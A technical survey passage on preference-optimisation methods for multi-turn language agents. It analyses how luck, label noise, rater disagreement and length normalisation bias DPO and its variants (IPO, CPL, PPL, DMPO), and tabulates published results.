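When numerical scores are available, training can average out the luck term without a value network. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) starts two continuations from the same point in a conversation and trains the difference between the log-ratios of the first diverging responses to match the difference between the final scores. The loss is a squared error, which is lowest at the average of its targets. In the railway example, the difference between A and B is 9 points in a fifth of cases and −1 in the rest, which averages to 1. Individual differences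 still contain as much luck as before, but it causes a bias only when they are turned into preferences before averaging.

Another way to limit the effect of luck is to compare single actions. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) pairs an expert's action with one that the model in training proposes in the same state, and labels the expert's action as preferred. No random reply comes between the action and its label, so luck can't affect the comparison directly. The method depends on how well the expert chooses. If the expert trajectories were selected because they ended well, luck may already have influenced which actions count as expert.

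### Which papers state the assumption

Most of the papers that extended DPO to many steps, including those by Rafailov and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, state that they need deterministic transitions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses the formula for complete trajectories that produced the 0.999 above, but its analysis of DPO first assumes deterministic transitions, which make the formula correct.

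*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) concedes that no loss of this kind can rigorously optimise the reinforcement learning objective in changing multi-turn environments. It presents its own loss as a good approximation that is exact in many cases, but gives no bound on the error in the other cases.

The more recent *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* includes random tool outputs and verifier verdicts in its trajectory probability. It then applies the one-step solution to whole trajectories, a derivation that does not require the tools or the verifier to be deterministic. If the loss is computed from the planner's own actions, the probabilities of the tool outputs cancel, but luck can still affect which trajectory is preferred. To make supervision less coarse, the paper compares similar intermediate states from the two trajectories. This addresses how credit is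 divided between steps, but does not correct for luck within a step.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, trace the assumption to language model training, where a prompt and a response fully determine the resulting text. They argue that it becomes a limitation where outcomes also depend on chance. They focus mainly on datasets that mix trajectories from several policies. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced a trajectory may attribute a difference in skill to chance, so they label each trajectory with its policy. Their experiments use simulated robots, so they don't show how serious the problem is for conversations.

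### How large the bias is in practice

No published experiment appears to have measured this bias in a language model. The examples prove that the bias can reverse a preference, but they don't show how often real conversations involve enough randomness to do so.

The closest evidence comes from a test by Gao and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-70B played the user in conversations of up to five turns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods, including DPO, which learns only which response led to the higher score, and REBEL, which learns from the size of the difference in scores. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the same model before this training in 500 conversations. The table gives the average win rates for DPO and REBEL over the five turns, in percent.

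| What the model trained on | DPO | REBEL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, with stored history and stored responses | 45.76 | 46.72 | 0.96 |
| Last turn, with stored history and new responses | 51.64 | 51.52 | −0.12 |
| Last turn, with new history and new responses | 53.68 | 54.24 | 0.56 |
| Any turn, with stored history and the conversation continued to the end | 52.72 | 54.18 | 1.46 |

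In the first three rows, no user reply follows the response that the model trains on, so the luck term is absent. In the last row, the simulated user may reply several times before the reward model scores the conversation. REBEL's lead is largest there, as the theory predicts. But with 500 conversations, the win rate for a single turn has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and averaging over turns of the same conversations reduces this by an unknown amount. The lead of 1.46 points could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap between it and the leads in the other rows.

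REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' own method for conversations, reached 56.64%, almost four points more than DPO in the last row. It also generates the conversation history with the current model instead of taking it from a dataset. They credit much of the gain to this change, so the four-point difference can't be used to estimate the bias.

Clearer measurements exist outside language models. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied imitation-learning agents that receive a target reward and copy the actions that led to it in their data. In one test, a safe action always earns 1 point, while two gambles have random rewards and lose on average. A third of the trajectories that earned exactly 1 point came from gambling. An agent that copies these trajectories therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 points on average, even with infinite data.

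Paster and colleagues compared three methods on tasks where the best possible expected score was always 1.0. Decision Transformer copies actions according to the reward they happened to earn. ESPER, their own method, groups trajectories so that the groups carry no information about the environment's randomness, and uses each group's average reward. CQL learns action values.

| Task | Copying by realised reward | ESPER | CQL |
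|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Ignoring luck hurt performance in all three tasks. The agent in these experiments imitates successes rather than learning from pairs, so the size of its errors doesn't carry over to DPO, although the cause is the same. The proposed correction also has a risk, since a value function helps only if it is accurate enough. In Connect Four, CQL, which estimates values, did worse than the method that ignored luck.

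Paster and colleagues add that the usual tests in their field were deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem. Much of the evidence for multi-turn DPO has the same limitation, because it comes from school mathematics problems solved with a Python interpreter, where chance has almost no effect on the tool's replies. *Not Every User Says It All* trains language agents with imperfect simulated users, but it uses reinforcement learning and varies how much of the user's reply reaches the agent. It therefore tests the effect of missing information and doesn't show how random replies affect a pairwise loss.

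A direct test would be fairly simple. Developers could replay each candidate action many times in an agent task with a simulated user. They would then train one model with DPO on pairs labelled by a single outcome, and another on the same pairs labelled by the average outcome. If the two models behaved alike, developers could ignore the luck term for that task. The variance across the replays would also show how large the bound on C is for real conversations.

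## What a human comparison is assumed to express

In the railway example, DPO learned the right policy from raters who judged the assistant's decision and the wrong one from raters who judged the outcome, although both groups followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The model relates scores to choice probabilities but leaves open what a trajectory's score measures. Even for single responses, people's choices can depart from the model in several ways.

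### One scale for all responses

The log-odds of a choice are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of preferring the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between the two scores, so they must add up across three responses:

log-odds(y₁ over y₃) = log-odds(y₁ over y₂) + log-odds(y₂ over y₃)

If judges prefer the question about the traveller's ticket to the advice 73.1% of the time, and prefer the advice to the expression of sympathy at the same rate, they must prefer the question to the expression of sympathy 88.1% of the time.

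Cyclic preferences violate this rule. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank the responses from best to worst. The first group's order is question, advice, sympathy, the second's is advice, sympathy, question, and the third's is sympathy, question, advice. Each rater is consistent, yet across all raters the question beats the advice, the advice beats the sympathy, and the sympathy beats the question, each in two thirds of comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, each response wins half of its comparisons and the best-fitting scores are equal, so DPO does not move the policy away from the reference model. If the data omit the pair of question and sympathy, the fitted scores imply that the question beats the sympathy 80% of the time, but it actually wins only 33% of the time.

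Preferences can also fail to fit a set of scores in a milder way, without forming a cycle. For example, two copies of the same advice might differ only by a typing error in one, and judges might like a quite different third response about as much as either copy. They would prefer the clean copy to the faulty one 99% of the time because the error is easy to see, but each copy would win about half of its comparisons with the third response. No set of scores can reproduce these rates. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that the clean copy beats the faulty one 81% of the time and the third response 68% of the time, because scores can represent an easy comparison only as a large difference in quality.

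Most preference datasets can't reveal either failure, since they record one choice per pair and seldom include all three pairs of a triple. Datasets built from numerical ratings, such as the one used for *Apertus 1.5*, can't contain a cycle, because the response with the higher rating is always labeled as preferred.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

When one response wins every comparison, the KL penalty no longer restrains DPO, and the penalty is already much weaker before preferences become unanimous. If one response is preferred with probability p, DPO fits a gap of log(p / (1 − p)) between the implicit rewards, so the ratio of the two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a 90% preference multiplies that ratio by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

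Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replied with Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the general objective from which they start:

E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy μ, and Ψ is a function that converts a win probability into a reward. If Ψ returns the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward is the score difference and the objective is that of ordinary RLHF. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the win probability itself as the reward, which can never exceed 1. Its loss is

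L_IPO = E[(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − ½)²]

where r̂ is again the implicit reward. A gap of more than ½ costs as much as one that is too small by the same amount, so training stops widening it. When the data contain choices in both directions, the targets ½ and −½ average out to a gap of p − ½. The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1. "Change in ratio" is the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's.

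| First response wins | DPO gap | Change in ratio | IPO gap | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 22,000 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 0.40 | 55 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.49 | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 148 |

The survey reports that DPO overfitted in a small artificial experiment while IPO did not, and it describes IPO as free of any preference model. The loss indeed makes no assumption about how choices arise, but IPO pays for this with information about the size of a preference. Leads of 5 and 10 points both give a gap of about ½. Its reward also depends on μ, because a response's win rate depends on what it competes against. (According to the survey, an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, one of the methods that treat training as a game.)

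### Label noise

The Bradley-Terry model expects judges to be inconsistent when two scores are close. It doesn't expect a rater to misread the prompt or click the wrong button. If a label is flipped with probability ε regardless of the responses, the recorded win rate is

q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

When 20% of choices are flipped at random (ε = 20%), the question's win rate over the advice falls from 73.1% to 63.9%, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.57. A true gap of 5 falls to 1.36, and no fitted gap can exceed log 4, or about 1.39. Random flips therefore shrink large gaps far more than small ones, and changing β can't undo this. Random flips don't reverse the order of two responses if ε is below one half, but one-sided errors can. If raters recorded 40% of their choices for the question as choices for the advice and made no other mistakes, the question would win only 43.9% of the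 recorded comparisons.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this shift in the DPO optimum for general error rates and reviews earlier remedies. One remedy, cDPO, replaces each hard label with a soft one. If a developer assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, a response that won its only comparison gets a target gap of log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. Other remedies correct the loss for the expected errors, filter out suspicious pairs, or give less influence to pairs the model is uncertain about.

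Qu and colleagues instead weight each recorded choice. If choices for the first response have weight g₁ and choices for the second have weight g₂, the fitted gap moves by log(g₁/g₂). In the example with 20% random flips, a weight ratio of 1.54 would restore the correct gap of 1. Calculating that ratio requires the true win rate, which nobody knows, so a small network learns the weights. It is trained to find weights that keep the model's prediction about a pair the same when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. Qu and colleagues report better results than several DPO variants on summaries and assistant dialogues, especially at medium and high noise rates. They added the noise by flipping labels at random. A bias that raters share, such as a preference for long answers, could survive the translation of a prompt, so checking for consistent predictions might not reveal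 it.

Developers can't distinguish labelling errors from weak preferences using win rates alone. A dataset with a true win rate of 73.1% and 20% of its labels flipped has the same observed win rate as one with a true win rate of 63.9% and no errors. To tell them apart, developers need other data, such as repeated judgements by the same rater.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose 70% of raters score response A one point above response B, while the other 30% score B five points above A. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second group chooses B 99.3% of the time. Overall, A wins

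0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−5) = 0.514

of the comparisons. Its average score, however, is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 relative to B. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response half of the probability, DPO picks A 51.4% of the time, whereas the optimal policy for the average score picks it 31.0% of the time. On the penalised objective with that average score, the trained policy is slightly worse than the reference model. At β = 0.1 the difference is much larger, because DPO then picks A 63% of the time and the optimal policy almost never does.

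As with luck, a large lead hardly counts for more than a moderate one. Two-stage RLHF could use the railway's reply to correct for luck, but it has no such advantage here. Its reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the judge's identity, so it fits the same small lead for A as DPO does and puts the average scores in the same wrong order. IPO also favours A, because A wins more than half of the comparisons.

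Hidden context is information that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, goals or instructions. If the dataset recorded which group each rater belonged to, a developer could fit a score for each group and average the two, but averaging them would still require assuming that a point means the same for everyone. The model infers the second group's five-point lead only from the fact that its members almost always choose B. Careful raters with a mild preference would make the same choices as careless raters with a strong one.

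The average is also a debatable target. Seventy percent of the raters prefer A, and a developer may think the majority should decide. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) aims for Pareto optimality, meaning that no change to the policy would benefit one group without harming another. In this example, that criterion alone doesn't settle the choice between A and B, since switching from either one to the other benefits one group at the other's expense. The developer has to make this choice whatever loss is used, because the comparisons don't determine it.

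### Three readings of a compared trajectory

When raters compare trajectories, it is no longer obvious which quantity the score sums. There are three main interpretations in the literature. In these, V and Q are the values under the optimal policy, and Q^π is the value of an action if the policy π that produced the data also takes all later actions.

| Reading | Score of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| Total reward | Σ r(s_t, a_t) |
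| Optimal advantage | Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] |
| Regret relative to the data policy, with a minus sign | Σ [Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] |

Researchers had usually assumed that people comparing two segments, short clips cut from longer trajectories, prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenged that assumption. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in another, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would say the second shows better driving. Total reward can also favour a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

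Under the regret model, people are assumed to judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls, which equals the summed optimal advantage with the sign reversed. For two complete trajectories with the same starting state and deterministic transitions, the sum telescopes, so total reward and summed optimal advantage differ by the same constant, V(s_0), for both trajectories. Total reward and regret therefore predict the same choices, which is why the distinction doesn't matter for single responses to a shared prompt.

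### What people's choices showed

To test the two readings, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each ordinary step subtracted 1 or 2 points, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. The workers saw these points as dollar amounts and steered the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices by 50 people.

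They then scored each reading's predictions by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, total reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Regret was clearly better, but the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the actual choices was only 57%, compared with 54% for total reward. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people more often chose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved.

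The regret model also did better with small datasets. When the researchers split the choices into 20 to 100 parts, leaving roughly 18 to 90 choices in each, a reward function fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than one fitted under the total-reward model. With ten parts or fewer, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those clips, it did worse than random driving.

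The game was deterministic, so this study can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when chance intervenes. With deterministic transitions, regret is the same as a quantity that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat as a separate model, the change in expected return:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_end) − V(s_0)

This quantity counts the rewards received and the future reward expected from the end state, including any part of either that is due to luck. When replies are random, it equals the summed optimal advantage plus the luck term C. The 2022 study therefore supports both models equally.

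Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that developers can influence which model raters follow, so what a comparison expresses depends partly on how developers collect it. In one experiment, about 40 people per group saw either the total reward or the regret of each clip while choosing. In another, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two. Both interventions moved choices significantly towards the intended model. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, only training in total reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. Changing only the question that raters answered had a significant effect for some models and settings but not for others.

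### Contrastive Preference Learning

If raters do judge optimal advantage, developers can learn a policy from their choices without fitting a reward or a value function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use an objective that rewards a policy for staying random instead of penalising it for leaving a reference model, which amounts to a reference model that treats all actions alike. The optimal policy then satisfies

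β log π*(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Replacing the advantage in the regret model with this log-probability, and π* with the policy in training, gives the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

L_CPL = −E[log σ(β Σ_t γᵗ log π_θ(a_t^w | s_t^w) − β Σ_t γᵗ log π_θ(a_t^l | s_t^l))]

The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and w and l again mark the preferred and rejected trajectories. With γ = 1, this loss is the trajectory version of the DPO loss without the reference model. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited choices from raters who follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy in any Markov decision process. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also presents CPL as a remedy for the flawed total-reward assumption and the demands of reinforcement learning.

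With limited data, a policy trained with CPL, like one trained with DPO, can fit the comparisons while favouring actions nobody compared. Hejna and colleagues counter this with a factor λ that gives less weight to the log-probabilities of the rejected trajectory. They tested CPL on simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat them on five of six tasks.

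### Why the loss can be right when replies are random

Random replies don't affect the link between implicit reward and advantage, because Q already averages over them. Adding up the steps gives

Σ_t β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = Σ_t [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

This equation holds whether transitions are deterministic or stochastic. Random transitions mattered in the earlier derivation only at the step that converted the sum of advantages into total reward. If raters compare the advantages themselves, that step is unnecessary and the trajectory version of the DPO loss is correct. The two trajectories don't have to start in the same state or run to the end, because the equation leaves no state values that need to cancel.

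For the railway example, the table shows how often raters prefer the request for a seat (A) to the refund form (B). In the middle row, raters discount half of the luck. With β = 1, the last column is also the trained policy's probability of A.

| What raters judge | A wins if the railway agrees | A wins if it refuses | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| The outcome, with half the luck discounted | 99.3% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
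| The outcome | 99.99% | 26.9% | 41.5% |

Only the first row leads to the optimal policy, but partial discounting still gives the correct order. If raters vary, with some comparisons judged purely by outcome and the rest purely by decision, the order reverses only if more than about 73% are judged by outcome.

The equation doesn't exactly fit even raters who judge decisions. Its advantage is defined for the policy that is best after the KL penalty, and no rater knows β or the reference model. Knox and colleagues define regret without any penalty. In the railway example, A and B differ by one point under both definitions, but the definitions can give different results when random replies are followed by further choices.

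A larger difficulty is that raters need knowledge to judge decisions, in this case that the railway agrees to one request in five. A rater who believed it was one in twenty would value A at half a point and prefer it to the form only 38% of the time. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on people recognising good decisions, which is less likely in fields they don't know well. Programs that check whether a task succeeded don't judge decisions, so agent preference pairs built from these checks express outcomes, and the luck term applies to them.

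Even two-stage RLHF can fail when outcome labels contain no errors. It worked on the railway's replies because a Bradley-Terry judge's occasional inconsistency reveals how large each difference is. Knox and colleagues construct a case without this information. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either loses 10 points or wins r points, with equal probability. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether r is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 points on average when r is 9 and 0.5 when r is 11. No method can learn which action is better from these choices, however many there are. Choices based on regret would differ between the two cases.

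Comparing single actions in the same state, as *Agentic-DPO* does, keeps chance outcomes from affecting the judgement. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) analyse such comparisons in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*. Both actions share the same V(s), so the difference in advantage equals the difference in Q. Assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with Q as the score, they prove that their loss recovers the optimal policy when transitions are random. Their method also beat two-stage baselines in a small grid world with random transitions and partly synthetic preferences. Like CPL, the proof depends on raters being able to judge what an action will lead to.

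### When advantage is mistaken for reward

If raters judge advantage but developers assume total reward, the reward model learns the advantage and reinforcement learning then treats it as a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that this mistake does no harm if the model learns the advantage exactly. The best action in every state then has an advantage of zero and all other actions have negative advantages, so choosing the action with the highest immediate score at each step is also best in the long run.

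The advantage reading can justify a common practice in training chat models, in which developers collect judgements of single replies in the middle of a conversation, then optimise each reply as if the conversation ended there. Under the total-reward reading, this practice ignores everything the reply leads to. Under the advantage reading, the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so optimising one turn at a time is correct. A rater who picked the question about the traveller's ticket because it would help later would give the right signal, but one who wanted an immediate answer would train the model to neglect later turns.

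A learned advantage is never exact, and its errors can change a policy's behavior when it is used as a reward. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't change if every score rises by the same amount, so the best action in a state may have a score above or below zero. If a loop, meaning a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point, has a positive total, the policy can earn unlimited reward by never finishing. If all loops have negative totals, it finishes as soon as it can. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using the learned advantage as a reward changed performance in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them. In a conversation, the corresponding errors would be an assistant that keeps asking questions and one that ends the exchange too early. Acting directly on the learned advantage, as CPL does in effect,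 avoids this problem.

### The policy that produced the data

The optimal advantage assumes that the best policy takes over after each action. But a recorded trajectory continues under the policy that produced it, and Cho and colleagues argue in their paper on policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) that this influences the comparison. In their example, the state that looks better in data from a weak policy is different from the one that looks better in data from the optimal policy. They use the term "likelihood mismatch" for the error of attributing such a contradiction to chance.

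The two readings differ for the assistant that can check a timetable. Checking loses the assistant half a point but lets it name a train reliably. Under the optimal policy, checking has an action value of 0.934 and skipping the check 0.620, so a rater who judges by optimal advantage prefers checking 57.8% of the time. If the trajectories instead come from the reference model, which names a train half the time whether or not it has checked, both actions are worth exactly 0.5. A rater who judges each action by how this model would continue is therefore indifferent. DPO or CPL would treat that indifference as information about the optimal policy and learn nothing about the benefit of checking.

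Cho and colleagues prove that the gap between the two action values is β times a sum of KL divergences:

Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) = β · D(π ‖ π*; s, a)

Here D is the expected total divergence of the data policy from the optimal policy in the states after the action. In the timetable example, it is 0.434 after checking and 0.120 after skipping, which accounts for the whole difference. PPL subtracts this term from the score of each action:

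score(s_t, a_t) = β log π_θ(a_t | s_t) − β · D(π ‖ π_θ; s_t, a_t)

PPL then sums the scores over each trajectory and applies the usual logistic loss to the difference. Calculating D exactly would require new rollouts from every step, so Cho and colleagues approximate it with the average log-ratio between the data policy and the trained policy over the next L recorded steps. With L = 0, PPL becomes CPL.

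The experiments compared the methods on six MetaWorld tasks, using data from one type of policy or a mixture that included policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. "Dense" datasets contain comparisons of all pairs of segments, while "sparse" ones use each segment only once. P-IQL first learns a reward function and then a policy, and the imitation baseline copies the preferred segments. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

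| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of policy, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One type of policy, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL has the highest average on every kind of data and beats CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. But it comes first in only 14 of the 24, so Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that it consistently outperforms the other methods. For example, P-IQL does better on the door-opening task in all four datasets. CPL does worse on average than copying the preferred segments, which contrasts with the results of Hejna and colleagues. The labels may be part of the reason, since Cho and colleagues say that theirs may be noisier than those in the original CPL experiments.

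Replacing the policy labels with the assumption that each recorded action had been certain lowered performance slightly with one type of policy and substantially with mixed policies. Knowing the source of a trajectory thus seems to matter most when the sources differ. Language model datasets often mix sources, as *Apertus 1.5* did with its 24 models, but for single responses the correction is zero because no further action follows. The correction could matter for conversations in which different models wrote the later turns. However, a trained critic labelled the robot data using estimated regret, so the experiments don't show whether people compare conversations this way.

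## Objectives designed for multi-turn training

DPO on whole trajectories is correct if transitions are deterministic, or if raters judge decisions and know the transition probabilities. Conversations with real users often meet neither condition. Agent developers also have to handle attempts of different lengths, since one attempt at a task may take three turns and another thirty. Researchers have responded by changing what the KL penalty applies to, what the loss has to match, or what counts as the best policy.

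### DMPO and the single partition function

The ordinary multi-step objective penalises the policy at each state for departing from the reference model. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* proposes a loss, DMPO, that instead penalises changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. This visit frequency, d^π(s, a), is the occupancy measure of the policy π. A visit at step t counts γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The objective is

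E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(d^π ‖ d^ref), with s and a drawn from d^π

This has the same form as the objective for a single response, with state-action pairs in place of responses, so its solution has the same form too:

d*(s, a) = d^ref(s, a) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z

All state-action pairs belong to one distribution, so there is only one Z. Solving for the reward gives β log(d*/d^ref) + β log Z for every pair. In the discounted total reward of a trajectory with T turns, β log Z is therefore multiplied by 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.9 this factor is 2.71 for three turns and 4.10 for five, so the term does not cancel between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO divides each total by this factor, which leaves a single β log Z on each side of the comparison, so the term cancels.

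The loss still depends on the ratio of visit frequencies. The agent reaches turn t only by taking all the earlier actions, so d^π(s_t, a_t) is proportional to the product of the policy's action probabilities up to and including a_t, multiplied by the transition probabilities. (The published equation omits the last action, but the weights derived from it include that action.) The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the log of the ratio is a sum of log-ratios over all turns up to and including t.

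The first action's log-ratio thus enters the term for every turn, while the last action's enters only its own. With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the normalised discounts are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. The first action collects all three and gets a weight of 1, the second collects the last two and gets 0.631, and the third gets 0.299. Counting turns from zero, the general formula is

φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

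The DMPO loss is the trajectory version of the DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by φ(t, T).

| Discount factor | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.299 |
| γ close to 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Early turns count more even without discounting, whereas DPO gives every turn a weight of 1.

### Was the partition function really in the way?

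The paper justifies the new penalty by arguing that under the usual one, the partition function Z depends on the current state and so can't cancel over several turns. The telescoping sum shows that this is wrong for deterministic transitions. The paper's argument uses the one-step solution, which has the immediate reward in the exponent, but a multi-step problem needs the action value Q there. In the timetable example, log Z is 1.434 after a check and 0.620 after skipping it. With immediate rewards, the difference of 0.814 would stay in the comparison. With Q, the first action's log-ratio already includes the value of the next state, which cancels the log Z term for that state.

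Discounting doesn't change this. If the KL penalty is discounted in the same way as the reward, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, with the same power of γ, so it cancels. The correct weights at γ = 0.9 are then 1, 0.9 and 0.81. When replies are random, the values don't cancel, but DMPO has no term for luck either. In the railway example, the assistant makes a single decision, so DMPO is identical to DPO and also picks the gamble 41.5% of the time.

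DMPO's solution for d* omits the Bellman flow constraint on visit frequencies, which says that an agent can be in a state only as often as its earlier actions and the transitions lead there. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) imposes this constraint explicitly. In the timetable example, with β = 1 and no discounting, DMPO's formula implies that the assistant checks the timetable in 3.7% of its steps but acts on the result of a check in 25.8% of them. These two shares must be equal, so no policy can produce d*.

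The paper briefly acknowledges this problem, which it says arises because each new state consists of the old state, the action and the environment's reply. It therefore calls its loss an approximation.

The loss does have a sounder justification when conversations have a fixed length and transitions are deterministic. Changing the first action alters the visit frequencies at every later turn, so for conversations of fixed length, the penalty on visit frequencies equals an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient at each turn. In the three-turn example, the coefficients are β, 0.631β and 0.299β. When transitions are also deterministic, the values of this modified problem telescope, and DMPO finds the best attainable policy for its own objective, even though d* itself is unattainable. In the timetable example, that policy checks 22.6% of the time, against 25% for the usual objective,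 because the penalty for changing the first action is now relatively larger.

This argument fails when trajectories differ in length. The second turn has a weight of 0.631 if the trajectory ends after three turns and 0.756 if it ends after five, so the penalty for an action would depend on how long the conversation eventually runs. DMPO is therefore exact only when trajectories have equal length, in which case there are no length differences for its normalisation to correct.

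### What length normalisation assumes

Dividing by length also changes the Bradley-Terry assumption in DMPO, so that judges compare trajectories by average reward per turn instead of total reward. Suppose each turn has a negative reward because it tries the user's patience. An attempt that loses 1 point over two turns averages −0.5, while one that loses 2 points over ten turns averages −0.2, so under the normalised model judges are more likely to prefer the longer attempt, even though its total reward is lower. With positive rewards, the bias favours short attempts.

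The paper also presents its derivation as an explanation of why length normalisation works in SimPO, a loss that uses the average log-probability of a response and has no reference model. The derivation doesn't carry over to SimPO, because DMPO divides the rewards by length and doesn't average the log-ratios. DMPO's weights on the log-ratios still add up to more for longer trajectories (1.93 for three turns and 4.65 for ten at γ = 0.9), whereas an average would give both trajectories a total weight of 1.

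### DMPO on agent tasks

The experiments use three simulated environments. In WebShop an agent buys a product that fits a description, in ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks. Expert trajectories are always the preferred ones. The rejected ones come from the fine-tuned model, and in the "noisy" setting they include attempts with repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards in the noisy setting over three random seeds. "Unseen" tasks are of kinds that did not appear in training.

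| Task | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO leads in eight of ten comparisons, but the largest gap in the table is DPO's lead on ALFWorld's seen tasks. That set has only 140 tasks, each scored pass or fail, so a score near 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the gap.

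In the "clean" setting, with the worst rejected trajectories removed, the Llama model trained with DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop, 0.724 on ScienceWorld's seen tasks and 0.617 on its unseen tasks. ETO, which alternates exploration with DPO, scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611 respectively, and supervised fine-tuning alone scored 0.631, 0.568 and 0.560. Cleaning the data raised DMPO's WebShop score by 0.035, more than replacing DPO with DMPO did in the noisy setting.

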